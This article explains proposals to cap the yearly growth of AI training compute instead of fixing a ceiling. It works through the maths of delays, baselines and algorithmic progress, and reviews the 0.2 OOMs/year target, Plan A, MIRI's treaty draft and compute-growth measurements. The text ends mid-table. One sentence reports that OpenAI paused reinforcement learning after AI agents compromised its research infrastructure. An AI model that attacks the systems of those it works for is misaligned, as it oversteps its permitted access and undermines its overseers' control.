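# Capping the Growth Rate of AI Training Compute Instead of Its Level

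## What a growth cap is and how it differs from a ceiling

A growth cap on AI training compute limits how much the computation used to train the largest AI models may increase each year. The usual alternative is a ceiling, a maximum that stays fixed unless the parties revise it. Developers who reach a ceiling must stop building larger models, whereas under a growth cap they may keep scaling up at the permitted rate.

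Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, according to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Training GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2,800 times as much, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an early proposal for a growth cap.

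Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.2 OOM a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or 1.58, each year, which is 58% annual growth. The debate also often refers to the frontier, which means the most capable models at a given time and the developers who train them, and to installed compute. Installed compute is the total capacity of the AI chips that a company, a country or the world has in place, and analysts often express it as the number of H100s that would do the same work.

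### Why regulators look at compute

Most people who want to limit AI would rather limit what a model can do, as the notes to the draft treaty acknowledge. The treaty limits computing operations instead because, according to the notes, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while operations are relatively easy to define and measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists further advantages. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also keep chips from a buyer because chips are physical objects, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.

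The number of firms involved is also small. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Chip ownership is somewhat less concentrated. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

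Governments have already set compute thresholds that trigger duties for developers without limiting how much compute they use or how fast that amount grows. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling instead forbids training above a set level. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, examines a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a threshold, track the production of AI chips, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective.

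### Three rules in symbols

Let C(t) be the compute of the largest training run in year t. A ceiling is then

C(t) ≤ L

where L is a constant. A fixed-path cap is a schedule of yearly maximums from an agreed starting point:

C(t) ≤ C0·10^(g(t−t0))

Here C0 is the baseline from which permitted growth is counted, t0 is the baseline year, and g is the permitted growth in OOM a year. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets C0 at 10^24 FLOP, t0 at 2022 and g at 0.2, so its maximum is 10^25 FLOP for 2027 and 10^26 FLOP for 2032.

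An own-history cap limits each party to a percentage increase over its own previous use:

C_i(t) ≤ (1+r)·C_i(t−1)

The subscript i stands for one party, and r is the permitted increase. Either r or g can express the growth, since 1+r = 10^g.

The first two formulas are more alike than they sound. The fixed-path cap is a ceiling that rises on a schedule, and when g is zero it is a constant ceiling at C0. If the parties to a ceiling met every January and raised it by 58%, developers would face the same limits as under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year. The important differences are where the baseline sits, what happens to growth that a party does not use, and what happens when the parties do nothing.

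If negotiations over the limit deadlock, a ceiling stays where it is, but a growth cap lets the limit keep rising. Any level of compute, however dangerous, therefore becomes legal on a date that anyone can calculate in advance. One reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* objected on these grounds, preferring a moratorium until researchers understand the models better, and pointed out that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature increase per decade.

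The main argument for relaxing a limit automatically is that this reduces compute overhang, the computing power that a limit keeps out of training and that developers could quickly use if the limit ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that an overhang does harm only if developers evade the limit or governments suddenly lift it, so it favours a gradually rising ceiling over one that expires. A growth cap slows the build-up of overhang but does not stop it. If developers could otherwise expand by 0.5 OOM a year, the ratio of available to permitted compute would about double each year under a cap of 0.2 OOM, and about triple under a fixed ceiling.

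### Converting between growth rates

Sources report growth in different units, and the figures are easy to misread. For example, growth of "4x a year" is an increase of 300%, not 400%. If g is the base-ten logarithm of the yearly multiplier, the doubling time in years is 0.301/g.

| Rate as stated | Multiplier per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 0.15 | 24 months | 6.6 years |
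| 58% a year | 1.58 | 0.20 | 18 months | 5.0 years |
| Doubling every nine months | 2.52 | 0.40 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 OOM a year | 3.16 | 0.50 | 7 months | 2.0 years |
| 4x a year | 4.00 | 0.60 | 6 months | 1.7 years |

Moore's law, the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip, is a doubling every two years. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a range for how fast the training compute of notable models grew between 2010 and 2024, with fourfold a year at the low end. Over a decade, growth of 58% a year multiplies compute by about a hundred, doubling every nine months by about ten thousand, and fourfold annual growth by about a million.

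### How long a cap delays a given level

Suppose the largest training run today uses C0 and someone wants to know when runs will reach a higher level L. If compute grows by g OOM a year, the level arrives after T years, where C0·10^(gT) = L. Dividing by C0 and taking logarithms gives

T = log10(L/C0)/g

The numerator is the distance to L in OOMs. If L is two OOMs away, or a hundred times the compute of today's largest run, training runs reach it in 2/0.5 = 4 years at 0.5 OOMs a year and in 2/0.2 = 10 years at 0.2. A cap that slows growth from 0.5 to 0.2 OOMs a year therefore delays reaching L by six years.

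That delay grows in proportion to how far away a level of compute is. At these two rates, each OOM takes two years without the cap and five with it, so a level half an OOM away arrives only a year and a half late. A growth cap therefore does little about dangers that are close. A ceiling at L, by contrast, does not delay anything below L but blocks everything above it for as long as the ceiling lasts.

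The time to reach a given compute level is inversely proportional to the permitted growth rate g, so the same cut in g adds a longer delay when the cap is already strict. Cutting g from 0.5 to 0.4 OOM a year moves the two-OOM level from four years away to five, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 moves that level from ten years away to twenty.

The limit also depends heavily on the baseline. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets its baseline at 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2022. GPT-4 used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 1.45 OOMs more. At 0.2 OOMs per year, the limit would take a little over seven years to rise that far, so the proposal gives March 2029 as the date when GPT-4 would have been allowed. If the same cap had started from GPT-4 itself in March 2023, the limit in March 2029 would be about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times higher.

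All of this assumes that developers use their full allowance and that a given amount of compute always produces the same capability. Better algorithms undermine the second assumption, and the delays above don't include their effect.

### What a growth cap has to specify

The drafters of a cap must first decide what to count. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) divides measures for slowing AI into limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress itself. A compute growth cap limits an input to slow progress. Leicht considers input limits easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game.

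Counting the compute in the largest training run comes closest to the cap's purpose, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as part of a run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that most estimates include only the final round of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* adds a fine-tuned model's compute to that of the model it started from, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one run into two. Even a definition without loopholes would leave out the compute used for experiments and for inference (running the finished model), and more inference can make up for less training.

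A cap on chip production would apply to a few manufacturers instead of every developer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. But each year's production adds to the existing stock of chips. If factories delivered the same number every year, installed compute would still rise by a year's output, minus whatever owners retired.

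Capping installed compute deals with that problem, but it limits training compute only loosely. A developer can run the same chips for twice as long and get twice the FLOP. It can also use a larger share of the total for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100s at the end of 2025, and that organizations other than the top developers had much of the world's AI compute. A company that trains on a tenth of the capped stock could in principle expand its runs tenfold without any new chips, which is five years of permitted growth at 0.2 OOM a year. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. That would prevent this kind of expansion, but someone would have to separate research that improves capabilities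 from research that does not, and they admit that the distinction is hard to define crisply.

A growth cap can set one path for the whole world or limit each developer's growth relative to its own history. With a single path, as in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, no model anywhere may exceed the year's maximum, and a developer who is behind may catch up to it as fast as money and chips allow. An own-history cap stops followers from catching up with a leader that grows at the maximum rate. If a leader trains at 10^26 FLOP and a follower at 10^25, and both grow by 58% a year, the leader stays ten times ahead. The gap between countries is similar, with about 72% of global AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Letting both grow by the same percentage would preserve that ratio, to the advantage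 of the United States. A newcomer fares worst because it has no earlier compute to grow from, so an own-history cap needs a minimum allowance that anyone may use.

Baseline gaming means raising one's measured starting quantity before a cap begins in order to get a larger allowance later. Stalling the talks has much the same effect. Suppose the cap allows growth of 0.2 OOM a year, the baseline is the frontier on the day of signature, and the frontier grows by 0.5 OOM a year until then. Each year of stalling then raises the whole later schedule by 0.3 OOM, which doubles every maximum in it. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets its baseline at 1 January 2022, a date already past when the proposal appeared, so that delay brings no advantage. A commenter objected that everyone without a GPT-4 of their own would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and that a limit starting from the present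 frontier would be far more likely to be adopted. Both the reason for using a past date and the objection to it seem right, and no choice of date satisfies both.

Finally, a developer might not use all the growth it is allowed. Under a fixed-path cap, this has no lasting effect. At 0.2 OOM a year, a developer that trains nothing larger for three years can then go straight to the current maximum, four times its old level. Under an own-history cap, the same developer can grow by only 58% a year from its old level, so every later maximum is a quarter of what it could have been. It therefore has a reason to increase its compute every year, even if it has no use for a larger model. Economists call this kind of response a ratchet effect, a change in behaviour that occurs when current performance sets a future target or allowance.

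Letting parties save unused growth would remove the incentive, but it would also bring back the sudden jumps. The rule would become C_i(t) ≤ (1+r)^(t−t0)·C_i(t0), which is a fixed-path cap with a separate baseline for each party. One compromise could be to let unused growth expire after, say, one year. At 58% a year, the largest permitted jump would then be a factor of 2.5.

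## The written proposals and how they set the limit

OpenAI suggested a growth limit in 2023 but settled almost none of these details. The suggestion takes up half a sentence in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its essay on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans). OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need a shared limit on how fast the compute used to create new models grows, but it did not name a rate or a baseline.

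OpenAI's reason was that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one. If models improve in small steps, people and governments can see what each model does and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. The company also thought AI might come to speed up its own development, and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. It added that society might need the extra time to adapt even if every technical safety problem were solved.

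The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, quoted OpenAI's sentence in its March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and replied that the time had come. But the letter called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which amounts to a temporary ceiling rather than a limit on the growth rate. A developer far behind GPT-4 could have kept increasing its training compute at any rate.

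Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, returned to the subject in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. For example, governments could set up a joint project that absorbs many of the existing efforts, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would back the agreement and audit any project above a certain threshold. Smaller projects would need no licence or audit.

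The founders considered stopping altogether and rejected it as risky and difficult. They argued that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of groups trying to build it is rising quickly. Preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

The founders' version limits capability, whereas the earlier essay proposed limiting compute. A capability limit also covers gains from better algorithms, but capability has no unit like the FLOP. Readers of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* discussed one substitute, a basket of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) whose average score could rise by only a set percentage each year. One reader compared it to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Developers could get around such a limit by working on kinds of problems that the basket leaves out. Test scores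 also stop at 100%, so regulators would have to keep replacing the tests. Another reader preferred to limit compute directly and use the basket only to adjust the limit.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models intended for release for two weeks in 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The computing power moved to other uses, so a limit on one kind of training may do little to reduce total computing use.

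### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from the spring of 2023, proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested the figure. The author modeled the proposal on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target, arguing that the climate target gave governments and companies a clear, measurable goal to coordinate around before they had agreed on how to reach it. The author offered no policy for meeting the 0.2 OOM target and no official justification for it, so that people with different policies and motives could all support it.

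The limit starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and its exponent rises by 0.2 each year. The post lists every year's maximum, and the table below shows some of them alongside common reference points for compute. The figure for the largest runs of 2025 is an Epoch AI estimate.

| Year | Maximum training compute (FLOP) | What the limit has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.98 × 10^23 | First year of the target |
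| 2022 | 1.00 × 10^24 | Baseline |
| 2027 | 1.00 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| 2030 | 3.98 × 10^25 | First yearly maximum above GPT-4 (2.8 × 10^25) |
| 2032 | 1.00 × 10^26 | Reporting threshold in Biden's executive order |
| 2036 | 6.31 × 10^26 | First yearly maximum above the largest runs of 2025 (5 × 10^26) |
| 2050 | 3.98 × 10^29 | Last year of the target |

The author estimated that training runs were growing by 0.5 OOM a year at the time. At that rate they would become 100,000 times larger in ten years, while under the target the same increase would take 25 years. The target is about the same as the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom.

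The baseline was set in the past so that no one could gain by delay, which means the target would at first have worked as a moratorium on anything larger than GPT-4. The post's release date for GPT-4 under the target, 29 March 2029, assumes that the limit rises continuously. In the yearly table, the maximum for 2029 is 2.51 × 10^25 FLOP, just below what GPT-4 used, so OpenAI would have had to wait until January 2030. An actual agreement would have to specify whether the limit rises continuously or once a year.

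The author saw the wait as a benefit. During what the post calls an "AI Summer Harvest", businesses and households would learn to use existing models, and goods would become cheaper and better. The author argued that society needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little extra benefit. This argument supports slow growth in general but gives no reason to choose 0.2 OOM in particular.

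The post suggests measuring compliance with a quantity it calls the effective training footprint. A model with random initial settings has a footprint of zero, and every operation used to train it adds to the total. If a developer combines several models into one system, their footprints are added together. The footprint also accounts for algorithmic gains. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given test score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by the same factor. For example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using a method that halves the compute needed has a footprint of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

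This makes the footprint a measure of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. The post does not spell out how strict this makes the rule. If algorithms improve by *a* OOM a year, actual training compute may grow by only 0.2 − *a* OOM a year. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a gain of 0.3 OOM, developers would have to shrink their largest training runs by about 21% a year to stay within the limit.

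Regulators could soften the rule by counting very few innovations as major, and many small improvements might then escape it. The author left the footprint out of the target and kept the wording ambiguous about how to measure growth. This makes the target easier to endorse, but two governments could sign it and later find they had agreed to very different limits.

Several readers worried about compute overhang. One described AI as moving from a small share of the world's computing to a much larger one, with AI compute growing faster than computing in general during the shift and at the same rate before and after it. The reader thought that a rule preventing the shift would always leave a large stock of other computers available to someone who wanted to rush ahead, but that if nothing slowed the shift, developers might rush into dangerous capabilities. The reader therefore favoured letting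 AI compute grow slightly faster than Moore's law, so that AI's share would rise gradually.

The target roughly meets that condition, but the overhang would shrink by only about 0.05 OOM a year, so a tenfold overhang would take twenty years to disappear. Moore's law also describes single chips, and buyers can order more of them. If AI chip sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the rate that You measured, the overhang would widen. Another reader accepted the overhang, arguing that stopping defectors from exploiting it might be easier than making very capable AI safe on a short schedule.

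The dispute over countries and companies without a GPT-4 led to a comparison with nuclear weapons. One reader pointed out that the non-proliferation treaty worked even though it let five states keep their weapons. The critic replied that it worked because those states could threaten everyone else with embargo or invasion, a power that GPT-4 does not give OpenAI. The critic added that most of the countries outside the treaty built nuclear weapons anyway. The author answered that a target is not yet a policy, and that the 2°C target had proved useful despite similar problems. That is a fair defence of the target as a rallying point, but anyone drafting a treaty based on it would still have to answer the critic's objection.

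### Growth limits and permits in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a growth limit is part of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this course, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the deal, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and all AI research becomes public. Companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work, Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026).

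Plan A slows algorithmic progress more than hardware growth. The participating countries try to get most improvement from additional compute, while separate rules control which models anyone may train. The growth limit applies later, when AI and robots can expand industry very quickly. The countries then confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres, and they let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. The American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

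Fourfold growth is 0.6 OOM a year, three times the rate in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* and well above the present growth in chip sales. The cap slows growth only because automated factories in the scenario could otherwise exceed that rate.

Whether the factor of four applies to yearly production or to installed compute also matters, though less than one might expect. Suppose chip production has been growing 2.5-fold a year, then starts growing fourfold a year, and owners retire no chips. Installed compute would grow 3.4-fold in the first year, 3.8-fold in the second and almost exactly fourfold after that. At that point, three quarters of installed compute would be less than a year old.

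Secondary accounts of the limit disagree. In their summary of a podcast interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe nations "capping growth at one doubling per year" through tradable compute permits. If both rates applied to chips, fourfold annual growth would produce 256 times as much as doubling over the eight years from 2032 to 2040. The doubling more likely refers to the whole economy, since Rodriguez and Cox mention it alongside growth in economic output of about 85% a year, which is a little less than a doubling.

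Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026), a critical article in Russian, gives a third figure, a limit of 30 million H100-equivalents. It also describes a halt to training until the end of 2029, while the total stock of chips still grows about a hundredfold by 2033. The limit presumably applies to a narrower use than all installed compute, such as developing new models, since the United States alone may have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

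In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes a cap-and-trade system in which companies would need permits to add robots or compute. Governments would auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Because the government fixes only the total and companies buy their shares of it, a new company can enter by buying permits, which a cap based on each company's own history would not allow. A robot permit in 2032 costs on the order of $200,000 in the scenario, so 80 million of them would bring in $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay the scenario's 2032 dividend of $45,000 to every American.

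The dividend is a large part of the political case for letting compute grow. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, and people without jobs might not support a plan that also kept the economy small. But a government that pays its citizens from permit sales will be tempted to sell more permits than it agreed to.

Auctions divide permits among companies, but the countries must first agree on how many permits each country may issue. One reviewer who largely endorses Plan A expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no baseline is the obvious choice. A limit proportional to population would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has.

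With compute the interests are reversed. About seven times as much AI compute has gone to the United States as to China since 2022, so a limit based on existing holdings would favour the United States, while a limit per head would give China four times as much as the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China should welcome the deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But China would lose that reason to sign if the baseline preserved the seven-to-one ratio. Negotiators might do better to settle robots and compute together, since each side could then give way on one.

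A permit system must also define which chips it covers, because many ordinary chips can do some AI work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A exempts consumer hardware unless its production seems on course to reach about twice the current level. Governments might then extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, require manufacturers to redesign them so they cannot train AI, or limit only the chips that have not been redesigned.

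Critics object that all this new hardware would make a race to superintelligence much faster if the deal broke down. Some of them would reverse the plan, letting algorithms improve while governments tightly restrict the supply of compute. One supporter of this version thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, acknowledges that this version would be easier to enforce.

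Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, have also proposed a smaller step that companies could take first. They estimate that limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They would use that year to set up something more durable. The delay is short partly because the limit is a share of a growing total. In their example disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research. If it cut that share to 15% while its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the compute spent on this research would return to its original amount in about 19 months.

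### The SAFE AI Act draft

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from some members of the US Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee frontier AI, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The draft has one Republican backer and was not law as of 4 December 2026.

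Like the OpenAI founders' proposal, the draft deals with capability, so the regulator would have to decide how to measure it. A power to require limits is more flexible than a schedule written into a treaty, because officials can adjust the limits as they learn more, but it would be harder for companies to plan around. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and at the present growth rate, quarterly sales of AI computing power would quadruple in that time.

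### Fixed ceilings

Supporters of a ceiling want developers to stop at a particular level of training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a treaty banning the development of AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a stricter draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is the 2022 baseline of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, so MIRI's limit is the same schedule with the growth rate set to zero.

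Under the MIRI draft, countries would gather their AI chips in declared data centres where inspectors can monitor them. An unmonitored facility could hold no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed those chips would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could break it quickly in one small facility.

One reader thought the 16-chip limit was a bit too low. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time. The reader argued that those runs had caused no catastrophe, so runs with less effective compute should remain legal. This is reasonable for the algorithms of 2025. But better algorithms would let later developers do more with the same number of operations, so a limit that was generous at signing could soon become dangerous.

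MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their agreement would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose sensitive information, and the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule. The researchers still prefer it because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous than all of this.

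Keep the Future Human, an essay that also argues against building superintelligence, sets its example ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training. It adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the training limit. The request would go to every company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there.

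Under the essay's counting rules, developers who train a small model on a larger one's output must also count the larger model's training compute. But the rules exclude trial models that people look at and discard, so a company could use a great deal of compute on experiments without approaching the limit.

A cap on growth can be stricter than a fixed ceiling. The schedule in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* stays below 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in *Keep the Future Human*, until 2037. It would restrict developers more than the ceiling until then, and less afterwards.

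### What lets the limit rise

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* raises the limit based only on the date. If researchers learned in 2030 how to make very capable AI safe, developers would still have to wait for the schedule, and if a model caused a disaster that year, the limit would still rise the following January. When one reader asked why the limit should rise at a fixed rate, the suggested reasons were that it might relieve pressure in the industry, allow people alive today to see AGI, or seem more reasonable to policymakers. These reasons concern whether people would accept the limit, and none explains why the larger models would be safe by the time they became legal.

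In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the ceiling stays in place until people can develop superintelligence safely, however long that takes. Someone has to decide when that condition is met.

The OpenAI founders' objection to stopping is strongest against a ceiling that may last for decades. If the price of computing halves every two years, a run that just breaks a fixed ceiling costs 1/32 as much after ten years, and many more people can afford one. If the limit instead grows by 0.2 OOM a year, the smallest illegal run after ten years is a hundred times larger and costs about three times as much as at the start. But the growth cap makes cheating more expensive by legalising the smaller runs, which doesn't help if those runs are already dangerous.

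Plan A allows production of chips and robots to rise every year but pauses the growth of AI capabilities in the mid-2030s, when AI does better than top human experts at nearly everything. Further progress then depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. If the fourfold growth limit stayed in force and industry used all of it, installed compute would still grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause.

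## Measurements of compute growth and what it leaves out

How long a growth cap would delay AI depends on how fast compute would grow without the cap and how much AI would improve despite it. No official body publishes the world's total AI computing power, so researchers estimate it from chip sales. Epoch AI tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips make up the large majority of the total. It takes sales from the manufacturers' financial documents and estimates quarterly figures by assuming sales were spread evenly over each reporting period. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, so the earliest growth rates are based on fewer companies.

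The nine-month doubling that You reported in October 2026, about 2.5-fold growth a year, is slower than earlier growth. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia has started shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July, so buyers may also be between chip generations.

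Growth in a single quarter can differ widely from the trend. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. A cap that counted chips instead of their computing power would have missed much of that increase.

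Installed compute has grown at a similar rate to sales. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was higher, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), but that average includes the surge of 2023.

### Growth in training runs

Training runs are harder to measure because the leading companies rarely disclose them. Analysts can estimate a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. If they know the size of the model, they can instead count about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Both methods often involve guesses.

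The training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That is 5.3-fold growth a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown a little more slowly. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and the largest runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26, eighteen times as much. That is between 0.45 and 0.7 OOM a year, depending on when in 2025 those runs took place.

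The size of the largest machines gives another check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. The number of chips in these systems and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, while the hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The record for a single site has risen faster since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

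| Quantity | Multiplier per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Installed compute, latest year | 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Installed compute, average since 2022 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Training compute of notable models, 2025 AI Index | 5.3 | 0.72 |

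Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If runs grew by 0.7 OOM a year and installed compute by 0.4, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double every year, unless developers kept training for longer. Growth in training runs will therefore probably slow to about 0.4 OOM a year even without a cap. A limit of 0.2 OOM would then halve the growth rate, which is a smaller cut than the proposals from 2023 assumed.

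The newest model is also not always the largest. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a regulator looking only at training compute would have recorded a decline. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training (the stages after pre-training) on a smaller model. Scaling up post-training on the larger model would have required more experiments and more high-quality data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

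### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing models from different years that reach the same score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compiles three estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year from prices, using only open models to remove the effects of competition and dividing out the falling cost of hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year.

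These figures agree well, but the full range of estimates is much wider. *The Closing Window* cites values from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Estimating is difficult partly because newer models differ from older ones in data, design and size all at once.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated some of these causes by experiment. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

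That is well below the usual estimates, but the experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, fifty million times less than the largest runs of 2025. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also point out that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large runs possible, since training tends to break down in new ways as models and clusters grow. An experiment with small models cannot measure that benefit.

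Some innovations save little compute in small models and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many techniques work like this, part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, and a cap would delay that part too.

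For a growth cap, the important quantity is effective compute, which includes these gains. If training compute grows by g OOM a year and efficiency by a, effective compute grows by g + a. The time to reach a level D OOMs away is then

T = D/(g + a)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which adds log10(3), or about 0.48, orders of magnitude (OOMs) to effective compute annually. If training compute also grows by 0.5 OOM a year, effective compute rises by two OOMs in 2.05 years. A cap that cuts compute growth to 0.2 OOM a year extends this to 2.95 years, a delay of about eleven months. Without algorithmic progress, the same cap would extend it from four years to ten, a delay of six years.

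| Yearly efficiency gain | Years at 0.5 OOM | Years at 0.2 OOM | Delay |
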